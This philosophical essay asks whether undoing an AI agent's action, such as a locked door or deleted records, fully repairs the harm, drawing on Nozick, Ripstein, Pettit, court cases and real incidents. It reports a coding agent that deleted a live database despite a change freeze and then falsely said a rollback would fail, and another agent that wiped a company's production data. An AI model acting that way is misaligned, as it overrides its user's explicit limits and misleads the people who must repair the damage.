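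The situation at 2:00 is different because the resident hasn't lost any time yet. She will lose 40 minutes if the agent locks the door, but she may lose none if it sends her a message instead. The whole loss depends on that choice, so the agent should count all of it. Anyone who asks at 2:41 how much harm the agent did should also count all of it, because the resident still lost the time even though nobody can give it back.

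The "typically small" cost in the table is also the cost of performing the undo. Like Kang and colleagues' recoverability score, it doesn't depend on how long the effect lasted. Zhai and colleagues don't present this as a measure of harm to other people, but a designer who used their classes as safety ratings could easily read "reversible at a small cost" as "nearly harmless".

Waiting can also change what undoing an action achieves. Suppose an agent deletes the calendar entry for someone's 3:00 job interview. If the agent recreates the entry at 2:30, she can still get to the interview. If it recreates the entry at 4:00, the calendar is just as accurate, but the interview is over. The deletion is reversible under the definition in both cases, because the definition covers the calendar but not her chance to attend the interview.

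### Lost time as a harm or a missed benefit

A defender of the agent might say that the resident in (b) didn't really lose anything. The 40 minutes lasted as long for her as for everyone else, and she lived through all of them. She only missed a pleasanter way to spend them, and missing something pleasant is not the same as suffering a harm. (The main accounts of harm disagree about this, especially if she was already sitting idle before the door locked.)

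I find the defense unconvincing because the agent took away the use of her afternoon, which she already had. If a bank wrongly freezes your account for a day, all your money is still there when it lifts the freeze, but few people would say you had only missed a benefit.

Courts have sometimes awarded damages for a missed chance. In the English case *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a woman had reached the last 50 in a contest for 12 theatrical engagements, but the organizer's invitation to the final interview reached her too late. Nobody could know whether she would have won, and the average finalist's chance was about one in four, but the Court of Appeal upheld an award of £100. The money compensated her but could not restore her chance, because the organizer had already filled the places.

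However, she had a contract that entitled her to compete, and courts are more reluctant to compensate a lost chance without one. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's mistake delayed a patient's cancer treatment by nine months and cut his estimated chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords held, three to two, that he could not recover damages for the lost chance. The ruling is weak evidence that the delay was not bad for him, because the judges were deciding which losses the law should make someone pay for, and they worried about how far such claims would spread.

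Lost time can count against an agent whether or not we call it a harm, so the label matters little to the sufficiency claim. It does matter when one person loses time so that another can save it. Suppose an agent changes the elevator schedule so that 100 residents each save two minutes a day and 50 others each lose two. If time is simply a benefit to distribute, the residents save 100 minutes a day overall and the agent has done well. If the agent has harmed the 50, many people would want more justification than a better total, such as the consent of those 50. The problem is much easier when the same person gains and loses, since most of us would gladly keep an assistant that saved us an hour and wasted ten minutes of it.

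### Small losses to many people

Suppose an agent that maintains a website accidentally signs out 100,000 users, and each of them spends one minute signing in again. Every account is then exactly as it was, but together the users have spent 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours, which is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. If each minute is worth +1, the total loss is 500 times the resident's loss of 200 in version (a).

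Hardly anyone would conclude that signing those users out was 500 times as bad as 40 minutes of severe pain. T. M. Scanlon gives an example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones at a television station and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station must interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. His injury won't get worse if the station waits an hour for the match to end, but Scanlon thinks it should free him at once, however many people are watching.

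If Scanlon is right, lost minutes can't add up to outweigh severe pain, but they can still count for something. If the station could free Jones just as quickly without interrupting the match, it clearly should, because of the viewers' enjoyment. The strong form of the sufficiency claim implies that the station would have no such reason, since it could restore the broadcast afterwards.

Some users will also lose much more than the typical minute. Most people who have to sign in again will barely notice, but a few will miss a train. If one user in 200 loses an extra hour this way, that adds 500 hours to the 1,667. A designer who rounds every lost minute down to zero will leave out those hours too.

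Losses too small to notice can also add up. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines a thousand torturers, each of whom presses a button that very slightly increases the current running through each of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the difference made by a single press, but together the presses cause severe pain. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because of what it does together with other acts, even if nobody can perceive its effect alone. An agent that delayed the resident by one second on 2,400 occasions would take 40 minutes from her, as in version (b), though she might never notice any of the delays.

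A rule that penalizes only irreversible side effects may let an agent repeat reversible ones indefinitely. In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh make this criticism of AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments that uses such a rule.

The arithmetic is simple. Let the penalty be c for each irreversible effect and 0 for each reversible one. If the agent locks the resident in n times and always unlocks the door, its penalty is n × 0 = 0, while she loses 40n minutes. At once a day, that comes to about 243 hours a year. Making c larger changes nothing, because the agent never pays it. And if a locked door gets the delivery robot through even slightly faster, the agent gains by locking it every time. (Some impact penalties do register delay, because they discount by the number of steps that a return takes.)

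A defender of the rule could correctly answer that enough repetition eventually does something irreversible, such as making the resident lose her job or move out. But the rule would then penalize only that outcome, and an agent that stopped just short of causing it could still take hundreds of hours from her without penalty.

### Incidents in which people reversed the damage

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). It then wrongly told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. His posts, which LatestLY (2025) reproduced, report both the deletion and the successful rollback on July 18, so the data was probably missing for hours rather than days.

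Lemkin got his records back, but not the time he spent investigating and repairing the damage. He could have lost much more time because of the agent's false statement about the rollback. Reversible damage lasts until someone learns that it can be reversed, and a user who believed the agent might have started rebuilding the database by hand. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account had he known what he later learned.

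The disruption from the PocketOS deletion of April 2026 lasted longer and affected more people. The agent deleted the data in about nine seconds, and Leib (2026) reports 30 hours of chaos afterward in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Rental firms use the software for reservations, payments and tracking vehicles. The company's founder, Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of them "literally cannot operate their businesses without us". Recovering the data did not help any traveler who had given up on a booking that Saturday and gone elsewhere. Much of the lost time belonged to people who had never used the agent and may not have known it existed.

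Driverless cars can delay people on the street in the same way. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymo cars stopped at intersections and held up traffic. Waymo suspended its service there and resumed it the next day.

Such a delay is more serious when it holds up an ambulance. In August 2023 San Francisco's fire department reported that two stationary cars operated by Cruise, another driverless-taxi company, had delayed an ambulance carrying a badly injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying the ambulance had room to pass, so the incident doesn't establish that the cars caused the death. But if a car does delay an ambulance, driving it away clears the road without recovering the lost time. The patient may have needed those minutes to survive, so the length of the delay matters even if the car was easy to move.

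## Fear, and the practice of harming first and repairing later

In version (c) of the locked-door case, the resident is afraid for 40 minutes, which counts as a harm of 120. That figure covers one person on one afternoon. Her neighbors will probably hear what happened, and the same agent controls their doors. If they begin to worry, the lock also harms people the agent never locked in.

The philosopher Robert Nozick built an argument on this kind of fear in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictured a line around each person, marking what others may not do to them without their consent. He then asked why we ever prohibit people from crossing it, instead of letting anyone cross who fully compensates the person inside.

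That policy is more demanding than the sufficiency claim, since it requires compensation and not just restoration. So if it is wrong to harm people and compensate them afterwards, it is hard to see how it could be acceptable to harm them and then just put things back.

### Nozick's argument from fear

By Nozick's definition, a payment c fully compensates person X for person Y's action A if X is at least as well off with both as she would have been with neither:

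U_X(A and c) ≥ U_X(neither A nor c)

Here U_X is how well off X is. The counterfactual account defines harm by the same comparison. In version (c), full compensation is anything worth at least 120 to the resident.

Nozick adds that Y owes only what a reasonably careful person would have lost. If the resident in (b) could have phoned the front desk and been out in ten minutes, but chose to sit there angry for 40, the landlord owes her for only ten. In a footnote, Nozick also asks whether the payment should satisfy X on the day of the action or on the day she receives it. He points out that using the later date would encourage people to cross the line, because time heals wounds. Someone who has forgotten 40 minutes of pain by the later date might be owed nothing.

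Nozick's argument starts with two cases of a broken arm. Suppose you hear that someone slipped in front of a house, broke his arm, sued and collected $2,000. You might think the money covers the injury, and even that he was lucky. Now suppose a man tells you that he may break your arm in the next month. If he does, he will give you $2,000, and if he decides not to, you get nothing. Nozick expects you to spend the month jumping at noises behind you, although the injury and the money are the same as in the first case.

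If the law allowed assaults on condition of payment, everyone would live in fear of being attacked. Nozick argues that making attackers pay for this fear as well would not solve the problem. The general permission causes the fear, not the individual attacker, and his victim would have felt it whoever the attacker was. Nobody would compensate the people who were afraid but were never attacked.

Suppose 1,000 people live under this rule, the fear costs each of them the equivalent of $50 a month, and two of them have an arm broken. The attackers pay the two victims $4,000 for their broken arms and, if we require it, $100 for their fear. The other 998 people bear $49,900 of fear without compensation.

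Nozick considers two ways around this. Attackers could compensate their victims at once and bribe them to keep quiet. But people would still know that the rule permits attacks, and if no victim ever spoke, they couldn't estimate their own chances of being attacked. Or someone could announce his plans and pay everyone the announcement frightened. Hardly anyone could afford that, and people would also worry about announcements they had missed.

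Not every crossing frightens people. If someone tells you he might take your car next month but will pay for its use and any inconvenience, you don't spend the month in dread. The argument therefore gives a reason to prohibit only acts that people would fear even if they were certain to be compensated.

### How deep the argument goes

Nozick finds it puzzling that people are afraid in such cases, because compensation guarantees that they will end up no worse off. They would still be afraid even if the man offered $500 more than full compensation and a machine did the arm-breaking, so that nobody had to worry about his getting carried away. Nozick's explanation is that fear is not a "global emotion", meaning that people fear one part of what is coming without weighing it against the rest. They can therefore fear a pro tanto harm while expecting no overall harm.

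His more serious doubt is whether the fear is a fixed part of human nature. People who grew up with frequent, random assaults might learn to tolerate the risk. If so, he says, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why we prohibit assault. The argument also assumes that having to pay compensation would not deter attackers well enough to keep everyone from being afraid.

I think the first of these doubts limits the argument but doesn't defeat it. Even if people got used to random assaults, the assaults would still break their arms, so fear isn't the only reason to prohibit them. The argument accounts for a further harm, which we would overlook if we considered only the victim.

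Nozick also sees no reason why one side should always get the whole gain from an exchange. Suppose the landlord would pay up to $50 to keep the third-floor corridor clear, and the resident would stay in for as little as $10. Any price in between leaves both better off, and if they settle on $30, each gains $20. If the agent locks the door first and the landlord pays full compensation afterwards, she gets only $10 and he keeps the whole $40 gain. Nozick calls the price that bargaining would have produced "market compensation", and thinks the best way to find it is to let the two sides bargain.

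Nozick doesn't want to prohibit every crossing without prior consent, since bargaining can be more trouble than it is worth. Sometimes nobody can reach the victim in time or know in advance who the victim will be, and punishing every accidental crossing would make ordinary life very risky. These are good excuses for someone who breaks a window to reach a fire, but poor ones for the building agent, which knew whose door it was and could have messaged her in a second.

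### The cost of a policy on quiet days

Suppose the building has 200 residents, and they all know that the agent locks someone in about once a week and always opens the door within 40 minutes. Say that this knowledge makes each resident's day worse by 1, the value of one ordinary minute. Over a week, the residents together lose 1,400 to worry, while the one person locked in loses 120. They would still lose the 1,400 in a week when the agent happened to lock nobody in.

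An engineer who went through the agent's log for that week would find nothing to undo. The harm comes from the residents knowing what the agent is prepared to do, so it results from the agent's policy rather than any one action. Nozick similarly says that his argument considers the effects of leaving an act unprohibited as well as the effects of the act itself.

Unpredictability also harms people who aren't frightened. Nozick writes that knowing one's plans are "liable to being thwarted arbitrarily" is itself a burden. If the resident starts leaving home 40 minutes early for one important appointment each week, she loses about 35 hours a year. She loses that time even if she leaves early calmly, as a sensible precaution, and the agent never locks her door again.

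The operator could try to avoid all this by keeping the lockings secret. If the agent chose only sleeping residents, as in version (d), no one would complain. But this is Nozick's case of the bribed victims. Once people learned that the agent locks doors without telling anyone, they would have no way to judge how often it happens, and they could suspect it of any night they had slept through. Waghmare and Sufi's rule that an agent should notify people after a restorable change at least lets them learn the true rate.

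How much fear the practice causes depends on the action. Nobody worries much that an agent might rename a file and change it back, so most of an office agent's work is probably closer to the borrowed car than to the broken arm. People may also get used to an agent that has always opened the door on time, and posting a schedule the day before would remove most of the fear. Some fear is also unreasonable. If residents fear an agent that has never locked a door and never would, they should be better informed, and it would be unfair to count their fear against the agent.

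### A false alarm that lasted 38 minutes

The locked-door case assumes that the fear ends when the door opens. A real false alarm suggests that this assumption may understate the harm the agent does. At 8:07 a.m. on January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a message to phones across the state, warning of an incoming ballistic missile and adding that it was not a drill. It sent a correction 38 minutes later, at 8:45.

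Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver studied 1.2 million tweets posted from six weeks before the alert until 18 days after it by 14,830 people who were probably residents, according to UC Irvine's *Tweets show lingering fear after Hawaii’s false missile alert*. Warren (2019) explains in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert* that they measured anxiety by the share of tweets containing words such as "afraid" or "worried".

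That share had been around 3% for weeks and reached about 8% on the day of the alert. Anxiety rose by 3.4% every 15 minutes while people waited for the missile, then fell gradually after the correction and took about two days to level off. Silver was surprised that the anxiety persisted even though 35,000 users had shared official tweets saying the alert was false. Some people did not know whether to believe the correction.

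The pattern varied with how anxious people had seemed beforehand. Those who had used no anxiety words took 41 hours to settle, and even then used more of them than before. A middle group took 23 hours. A small group that had seemed the most anxious used fewer anxiety words after the alert than before. Jones and Silver suggest this may be because they had realized how much worse things could have been. Even if that group benefited, this did not help the others.

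Counting words is a rough way to measure fear. Twitter users are not typical of the population, and someone who writes "I was so worried" the next day may be describing a fear that has passed. Some of the later tweets were also angry. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, which sorted tweets about the alert by theme, found shock and terror in the early period and blame for the people responsible in the later one. The word-count study is decent evidence that a correction does not end the disturbance at once, but weaker evidence of how bad people felt over the next two days.

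Even a faint aftereffect could matter, though. Suppose the resident in (c) is slightly uneasy for two days after the door opens, so that each waking minute counts as +0.9 instead of +1. Over 32 waking hours she loses another 192, more than the 120 she lost behind the door.

### A correction that arrived before the harm

The correction in Hawaii came after the fear had started, but a correction can fail to prevent harm even when it comes first, as happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. On October 20, 2025, an AI system that searches camera footage for guns flagged a pupil, Taki Allen, who was holding a bag of chips while waiting outside with friends after football practice.

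Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The system, made by Omnilert, issued the alert at 7:04 p.m. Safety staff had reviewed and canceled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who had not noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, about 17 minutes after the cancellation.

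Police made Allen kneel, handcuffed him, searched him and found nothing. He said afterwards that his first thought was "was I about to die?", because an officer was pointing a gun at him. In *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*, Tsui and Sottile also quote Omnilert, which expressed regret but maintained that "the process functioned as intended". That may be true of the alert system. The software raised an alert, trained people checked it, and they canceled it within two minutes. The system no longer showed an active alert when the police drew their guns.

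Much of the blame here belongs to people and to the way they communicated. The Baltimore Banner reported that, according to Maryland's inspector general for education, anyone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. But a design that relies on cancellation has to get the cancellation to everyone who might act on the alert. Cancelling it in the software takes one step, but each of the fifteen people who had received the notification also had to learn that it was cancelled.

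A month later, according to his grandfather, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting. His grandfather's wife, whose first child had died of a shotgun wound, could not talk about the incident without crying. She is in roughly the position of Nozick's unattacked neighbors, since the police never stopped her but she was frightened anyway.

In November 2026 Allen and three friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. Griffith (2026), in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, reports their allegation that school officials had no protocols to protect pupils against false alerts. According to the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert Litigation*, the four want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using this kind of system until they have proper procedures for checking alerts and passing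 on cancellations. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. The two requests match the two parts of Nozick's argument. Damages would go to the four pupils whom the police stopped, and the order would protect every pupil who now wonders whether a snack could bring armed officers.

### When European courts count fear as damage

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to compensation for material and non-material damage from a breach of its rules. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, after which personal data on more than six million people had appeared online. One of them sued because she was afraid that someone would misuse her data or blackmail her. The court held that such fear can in itself be non-material damage, even before any misuse occurs, but that national judges must check whether it is well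 founded.

On the same day, the court decided a case closer to a reversed action. The German municipality of Ummendorf had posted documents on its website that named two people without their consent, and it removed the documents about three days later. The court held that even a short loss of control over personal data can cause damage that entitles people to compensation, and that national law may not set a minimum level of seriousness for that damage. The claimants still had to prove actual damage, however slight, and not just a breach of the rules.

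A third ruling, in January 2024, limits this protection. An employee at an electronics store in Germany mistakenly gave one customer's purchase and credit documents to another customer. The store got the documents back within half an hour, but the first customer feared that someone might have copied them. The court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage if it is clear that the other customer never looked at the data.

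The difference between the two German cases has little to do with how completely the mistake was reversible. Taking down a web page and retrieving a sheet of paper both restore the earlier arrangement. What mattered was whether anything had happened to the claimants in between. Under these rulings, the resident in (c) would have a better case than the sleeper in (d), because her fear was real and she had good grounds for it. (The rulings apply only to personal data, so neither of them could use this law against the landlord.)

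They also leave Nozick's unattacked neighbors mostly without a remedy. The Bulgarian claimant could sue because the attackers had taken her own data. Someone who read about the attack and now worries about every public agency, but whose own data was not breached, has nobody to sue.

### What the Robodebt refunds left out

Repayment and compensation for Australia's Robodebt scheme came several years apart. From 2015 to 2019 the government used an automated method to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. The method took a person's income for a longer period from tax records and averaged it across the fortnights in that period. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden income while on benefits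 and receives a demand for money she doesn't owe.

The scheme is thought to have affected about 450,000 people. In November 2020 the government settled a class action by agreeing to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and to pay A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline in The Conversation. This restored the money to people who had paid false debts, but a refund does not undo the other harms. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment approving the settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), refers to the "financial hardship, distress and anxiety" that the scheme had caused to a great many vulnerable people.

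A public inquiry then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. The lawyers alleged that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. One of them told SBS that if they could prove this, people could have claimed damages for distress. The lawyers challenged the first settlement in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland described the sum as compensation for harms caused by an "illegal and immoral" scheme.

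The court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. In his judgment, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) called the scheme a "fiasco in public administration". The money is in addition to the refunds, the canceled debts and the payments from the first settlement, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people had registered, so the new settlement averages A$3,800 per person before the company that financed the lawsuit takes its share.

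The terms show which harms the parties thought were still outstanding. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) excludes the false debts and the interest on them, which earlier payments had dealt with. It offers up to A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience, and up to A$50,000 for injuries, including psychiatric illness. But the distress must result from a financial loss. Someone who feared debt collectors for a year before hearing that the debt was canceled, but who paid nothing, lost no other money and did not become ill, would apparently get nothing for that year.

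Her case is the closest to version (c). The government withdrew its demand, her bank balance never changed, and she suffered only the fear. The exclusion doesn't show that her fear was harmless, because distress is hard to verify across hundreds of thousands of people, while a financial loss leaves a record. Nor does the settlement prove that refunds were legally inadequate, since the government admitted no liability and people settle lawsuits for many reasons. But it would be odd to say that the refunds had already put everything right and that the A$475 million compensated for nothing.

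For some families no repair was possible. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* names two mothers whose sons died by suicide after receiving debt notices. A debt notice is about as easy to reverse as any official act, since one letter can withdraw it, but the people who sent the notices could not tell from that how recipients would respond.

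Compensation for the distress has also been slow. The administrators expect to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, up to 13 years after the first notices.

### Why repair is second best

In *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011), the legal philosopher John Gardner offers an explanation of why anyone owes repair at all, which he calls the continuity thesis. He argues that when you fail to do your duty, the reasons behind it still apply, so you now have a duty to do the next best thing. In his example, a father has promised to take his children to the beach today, but an emergency prevents it. The reasons for going remain, so he ought to satisfy them as well as he still can, for instance by taking the children another day.

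This explains why the agent is obliged to unlock the door at 2:40. The reason for leaving the door unlocked was the resident's interest in coming and going as she likes, and from 2:40 on the agent can serve that interest again. It also explains why a refund should include interest. Money that arrives three years late serves the original reason less well than money paid on time, and the interest makes up part of the shortfall.

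The thesis fits badly with a plan to harm first and repair later. At 2:00 the agent can still do its duty in full by leaving the door alone. If the agent locks the door because it can unlock it later, it chooses the next best thing while the best is still available. A father who skipped the beach because going tomorrow would be nearly as good would be misusing the same excuse.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held a view more favorable to the agent. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he wrote that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you don't. On that view, you can meet the obligation by keeping the contract or by paying, and nobody has a complaint either way. This is reasonable for some business contracts, where both sides care mainly about money and have agreed to the terms in advance. But the resident had not agreed to any terms, and most of what she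 lost was not money.

One objection to Gardner's thesis is that some reasons can't be served at all once the time to act on them has passed. A trip to the beach tomorrow can do most of what today's trip would have done. But in version (a), the reason against locking the door was the pain the resident would feel between 2:00 and 2:40. At 2:41 nobody can do anything that serves that reason even slightly. If the landlord sends her money, he serves some other interest of hers, so it isn't clear how the payment could be the next best way of sparing her the pain.

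A defender could describe the reason more broadly. Perhaps the agent's duty rested on the resident's well-being in general, which money serves. But a reason this broad applies to anything that would be good for her, whether or not the agent had ever locked her in. It would no longer explain why she in particular is owed something, or why the landlord owes it. The defender would have to add that this landlord owed the duty to her, and that the duty survives even where the original reason can't be served. That may be right, but then much of the explanation for why the duty survives is the relationship between them, and less of it is the continuity of the reasons.

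The thesis is also hard to reconcile with people's desire for an acknowledgment as well as repayment. Many victims of Robodebt would still want an apology after a refund with interest, because the government had treated them as cheats and returning the money doesn't withdraw the accusation. If the refund were as good as never having taken the money, they would have no reason to want an apology too.

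Neither objection supports the sufficiency claim, because a repair is incomplete to the extent that later action can't serve the original reason.

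## Violations of rights that leave no trace

In version (d) of the locked-door case, the resident never learns that the agent locked her in. She loses nothing under the accounts that measure harm by welfare, though she can still count as harmed under Hanser's event-based account. Many people would object to a landlord whose software did this to them. If they are right, the sufficiency claim fails even when nobody is worse off at any time.

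### The nap in someone else's bed

In *Beyond the Harm Principle* (2006), Arthur Ripstein describes an intruder who naps in your bed while you are out. Ripstein tries to remove every possible harm from the example. The intruder gets in without damaging the lock, wears a hairnet and lint-free pajamas, and puts his own sheets over yours. When he leaves, nothing is missing or dirty, and you never find out.

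Ripstein asks us to imagine the same nap taken with your permission. Nobody would see anything wrong with it, although its effects on the bed and on you would be the same, so the effects can't be what you object to. In his view, owning the bed means that you decide what it is for. Gardner, in *Ripstein on Private Authority*, quotes a later summary of this idea: "What you say goes simply because of your say-so." For Ripstein, the objection is that the intruder used your bed for a purpose of his own.

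You can wrong someone by damaging what belongs to her or by using it without her permission. Putting things back repairs the damage, but you still used what was hers without her consent.

The same reasoning applies to the sleeping resident. Under her lease, she decides whether she can walk out of her flat, not the agent. Suppose she had knowingly signed a lease that allowed the landlord to lock her door for up to an hour while she slept. Version (d) would then be unobjectionable, even though the door, the log and the resident's body would go through the same states. So a designer who records the building's whole history, instead of only its final state, still can't tell whether the agent wronged her unless the record also includes who had agreed to what.

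Ripstein was arguing against John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which society may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. In *Harm Principles*, Edwards separates several versions of this principle and sketches an argument that might support one of them. The argument is that the state may forbid an act only if it would give someone a grievance, and that nobody has a grievance unless the act harmed her or risked harming her. The second premise is very close to what a defender of the agent needs in version (d). If the nap gives you a grievance, that premise is false. Mill's principle could still be true, because it limits what society may forbid and leaves open which acts are wrong. Edwards argues that one harm principle survives the objection that it leaves out harmless wrongs.

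Some philosophers worry that a state allowed to forbid harmless acts will forbid whatever the majority finds immoral. Bird (2007), in *Harm versus sovereignty*, replied to Ripstein, whose rejoinder the same year dealt with legal moralism, the view that an act's immorality is reason enough to prohibit it. On its face, Ripstein's principle is much narrower. It applies where one person interferes with another's body or property, so it would not let neighbors ban what two consenting adults do at home, however strongly the neighbors disapproved. It would forbid an agent to use the resident's flat, but not to do something in the lobby that she merely finds distasteful.

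Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, thinks a sound principle needs the ideas of both harm and interference with a person's sovereignty over her own life, partly because some people can't run their own lives and still need protection. He also finds it odd that Ripstein thinks touching an unconscious person takes over her powers, since someone in a coma has no power to do anything.

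A defender of the agent could similarly argue that the lock overrode no decision of the resident's, because she was asleep. But unlike a person in a coma, she could have woken at any moment and decided whether to go out, and for 40 minutes the agent had already made that decision for her.

### A door that someone else can lock

John Locke makes a related point in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he has been longing to see. He wakes up, is delighted with the company and stays. Locke concludes that the man stays voluntarily but is not at liberty, because he couldn't leave if he wanted to.

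Locke wanted to separate liberty from willingness, and he didn't ask whether anyone had wronged the man. But his example shows that a person can lose liberty without missing anything she wants. If the resident in (d) had woken at 2:10 and read in bed until 3:00, she would have been in the same position as Locke's man. Someone who cares only about welfare will reply that an option she would never have used was worth nothing to her. That may be so, but then it is hard to explain why we would mind if the lock stayed on for a year and she happened never to try the door.

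Philip Pettit goes further in *Republicanism* (1997), holding that you are unfree whenever someone else can interfere in your choices as he pleases, even if he never does. His standard example is a slave who can do whatever he likes, but only because his kind master permits it. Isaiah Berlin had compared freedom to having doors open to you, and Pettit adds in a later essay that there must be no doorkeeper who could close them at will.

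The residents of the building have an actual doorkeeper. On Pettit's view, the sleeper's loss of freedom began when the landlord gave the agent unchecked control of the locks, and it didn't end at 2:40. The other 199 residents share it, including those whose doors the agent will never touch. None of them has to be afraid, or even to know about the agent, so this differs from Nozick's argument about fear. (Pettit reserves domination for people and groups, so strictly the landlord dominates the residents, by means of the agent.)

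Unlocking the door therefore doesn't restore the freedom that matters to Pettit. An inside handle that always overrides the lock would restore it, as would a rule that the agent can't lock an occupied flat without the resident's approval.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer object that freedom depends on how likely interference is. If the agent has a one in a million chance of locking a resident's door on a given day, she can expect it to happen about once in 2,700 years, and it seems strange to call her unfree. Pettit answers that a slave could then become freer by flattering his master, since a pleased master is less likely to interfere. This reply is convincing about masters but less so about well-tested software, which nobody needs to flatter. The residents would still depend on a landlord who could change the software's settings at any time, though.

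### Whether the sleeper suffers a harm after all

Some philosophers would rather broaden the concept of harm than accept that an act can wrong someone without harming anyone. They can say that people have an interest in controlling their homes and bodies, and that the nap and the lock both set back this interest. Suppose being able to leave is worth 0.1 per minute to the resident, even while she sleeps. She then loses 4 in (d), compared with 200 in (a).

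This makes (d) an ordinary transient harm. It ends at 2:40, and nobody can give her back the 40 minutes of control she lost over her own door. So the reply supports the view that all wrongs are harms, but not the sufficiency claim.

It is also unclear what this interest is in. David Owens argued in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012) that people have an interest in having authority over certain matters, so that whether an act wrongs them depends on whether they permit it. But the intruder doesn't take that authority away. The bed is still yours, which is why the nap wrongs you. If the interest is instead in having other people respect your authority, the nap does set it back. But then we are close to saying that the nap harms you because it wrongs you, and the harm can't also be what makes it wrong.

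Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, can deny that a single undetected nap is bad and object only to a general practice of such naps. People would buy better locks and sleep badly, and some intruders would be less careful than Ripstein's. John Gardner and Stephen Shute argued in 2000 that a harm principle permits a ban on harmless instances of an act if the ban as a whole prevents harm. Their example was the rape of an unconscious person who never finds out. But they thought this act is wrong because it uses a person as a mere thing, not because of the effects of the practice. Almost everyone agrees that such a rape wrongs its victim whatever other people do, which is powerful evidence against the view that only the practice matters.

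Property may be different from bodies here. In his comment on Ripstein, Gardner suggests that owners' authority could rest on the good that a whole system of property does, if it leads to less waste and cruelty than the alternatives. Even then, the system works by letting owners decide what others may do with their property, including when they decide foolishly. An agent that entered a flat without permission because it had calculated that this entry would do no harm would be ignoring the owner's authority to decide, which is what makes the system useful.

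Henry Sidgwick accepted in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, on utilitarian principles, it may be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. Applied to AI agents, this rewards concealment, because an intrusion that nobody discovers counts as better than the same intrusion that the agent then discloses.

The other problem is that agents rarely act just once. If the same software runs in many buildings, a decision to lock in one sleeper is in effect a decision about all of them. Suppose one sleeper in 1,000 wakes up and panics, a loss of 120. The expected loss per locking is 0.12, which looks negligible, but over 10,000 lockings it comes to 1,200, six times the loss in version (a).

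The four views have different implications for an agent that enters, reads or borrows something and then leaves everything as it was:

| What matters | Entering an empty flat | Reading a private file | Borrowing an idle computer overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use without permission (Ripstein) | Wrong | Wrong, at least if the agent had to use someone's device or account to do it | Wrong |
| Unchecked power (Pettit) | The power to enter matters more than the entry | As for entering, but what the agent learns may add to its operator's power | The power to take over the computer matters more than one night's use |
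| Interest in control | A small harm, over when the agent leaves | A harm that may last as long as the agent keeps the information | A small harm, over by morning |
| Effects of the practice | One undetected entry may be fine, but a policy of entering is not | Depends on what happens to the information | Same as entering |

The first two views also differ over permission. For Ripstein, a resident who freely agrees to the entry has no complaint. Pettit would ask whether she could have refused and whether she can change her mind. Anyone who treats unpermitted use as a wrong also has to account for an agent that enters without permission to shut off a burst pipe. The natural answer is that the entry is justified and that the resident should be told the same day.

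### What courts award when nothing is missing

Courts in England and America have long allowed people to sue over a trespass that did no damage. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a casebook chapter, includes a judgment about a man who surveyed land that wasn't his. The court held that surveying while marking the trees and surveying without marking them "differ only in the degree, and not in the nature of the injury". In such cases a court can award nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar that recognizes the violation of a right but doesn't measure any loss.

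English law treats imprisonment the same way, even if the prisoner is unaware of it. In *Murray v Ministry of Defence* (1988), a House of Lords case, soldiers had entered Margaret Murray's Belfast home and gathered her family in one room, but they told her she was under arrest only when they were about to take her away. Lord Griffiths said that a claimant need not have known of the confinement or been harmed by it, but that someone who neither knew of it nor was harmed would normally get only nominal damages. Murray lost because the judges found her detention lawful, but later courts have cited the principle. Lord Justice Atkin had written in 1919 that a person can be imprisoned while asleep, which is the situation in version (d).

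American law is less favorable to someone confined while asleep. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary that many state courts follow, a prisoner can sue for false imprisonment only if they knew of the confinement or were harmed by it.

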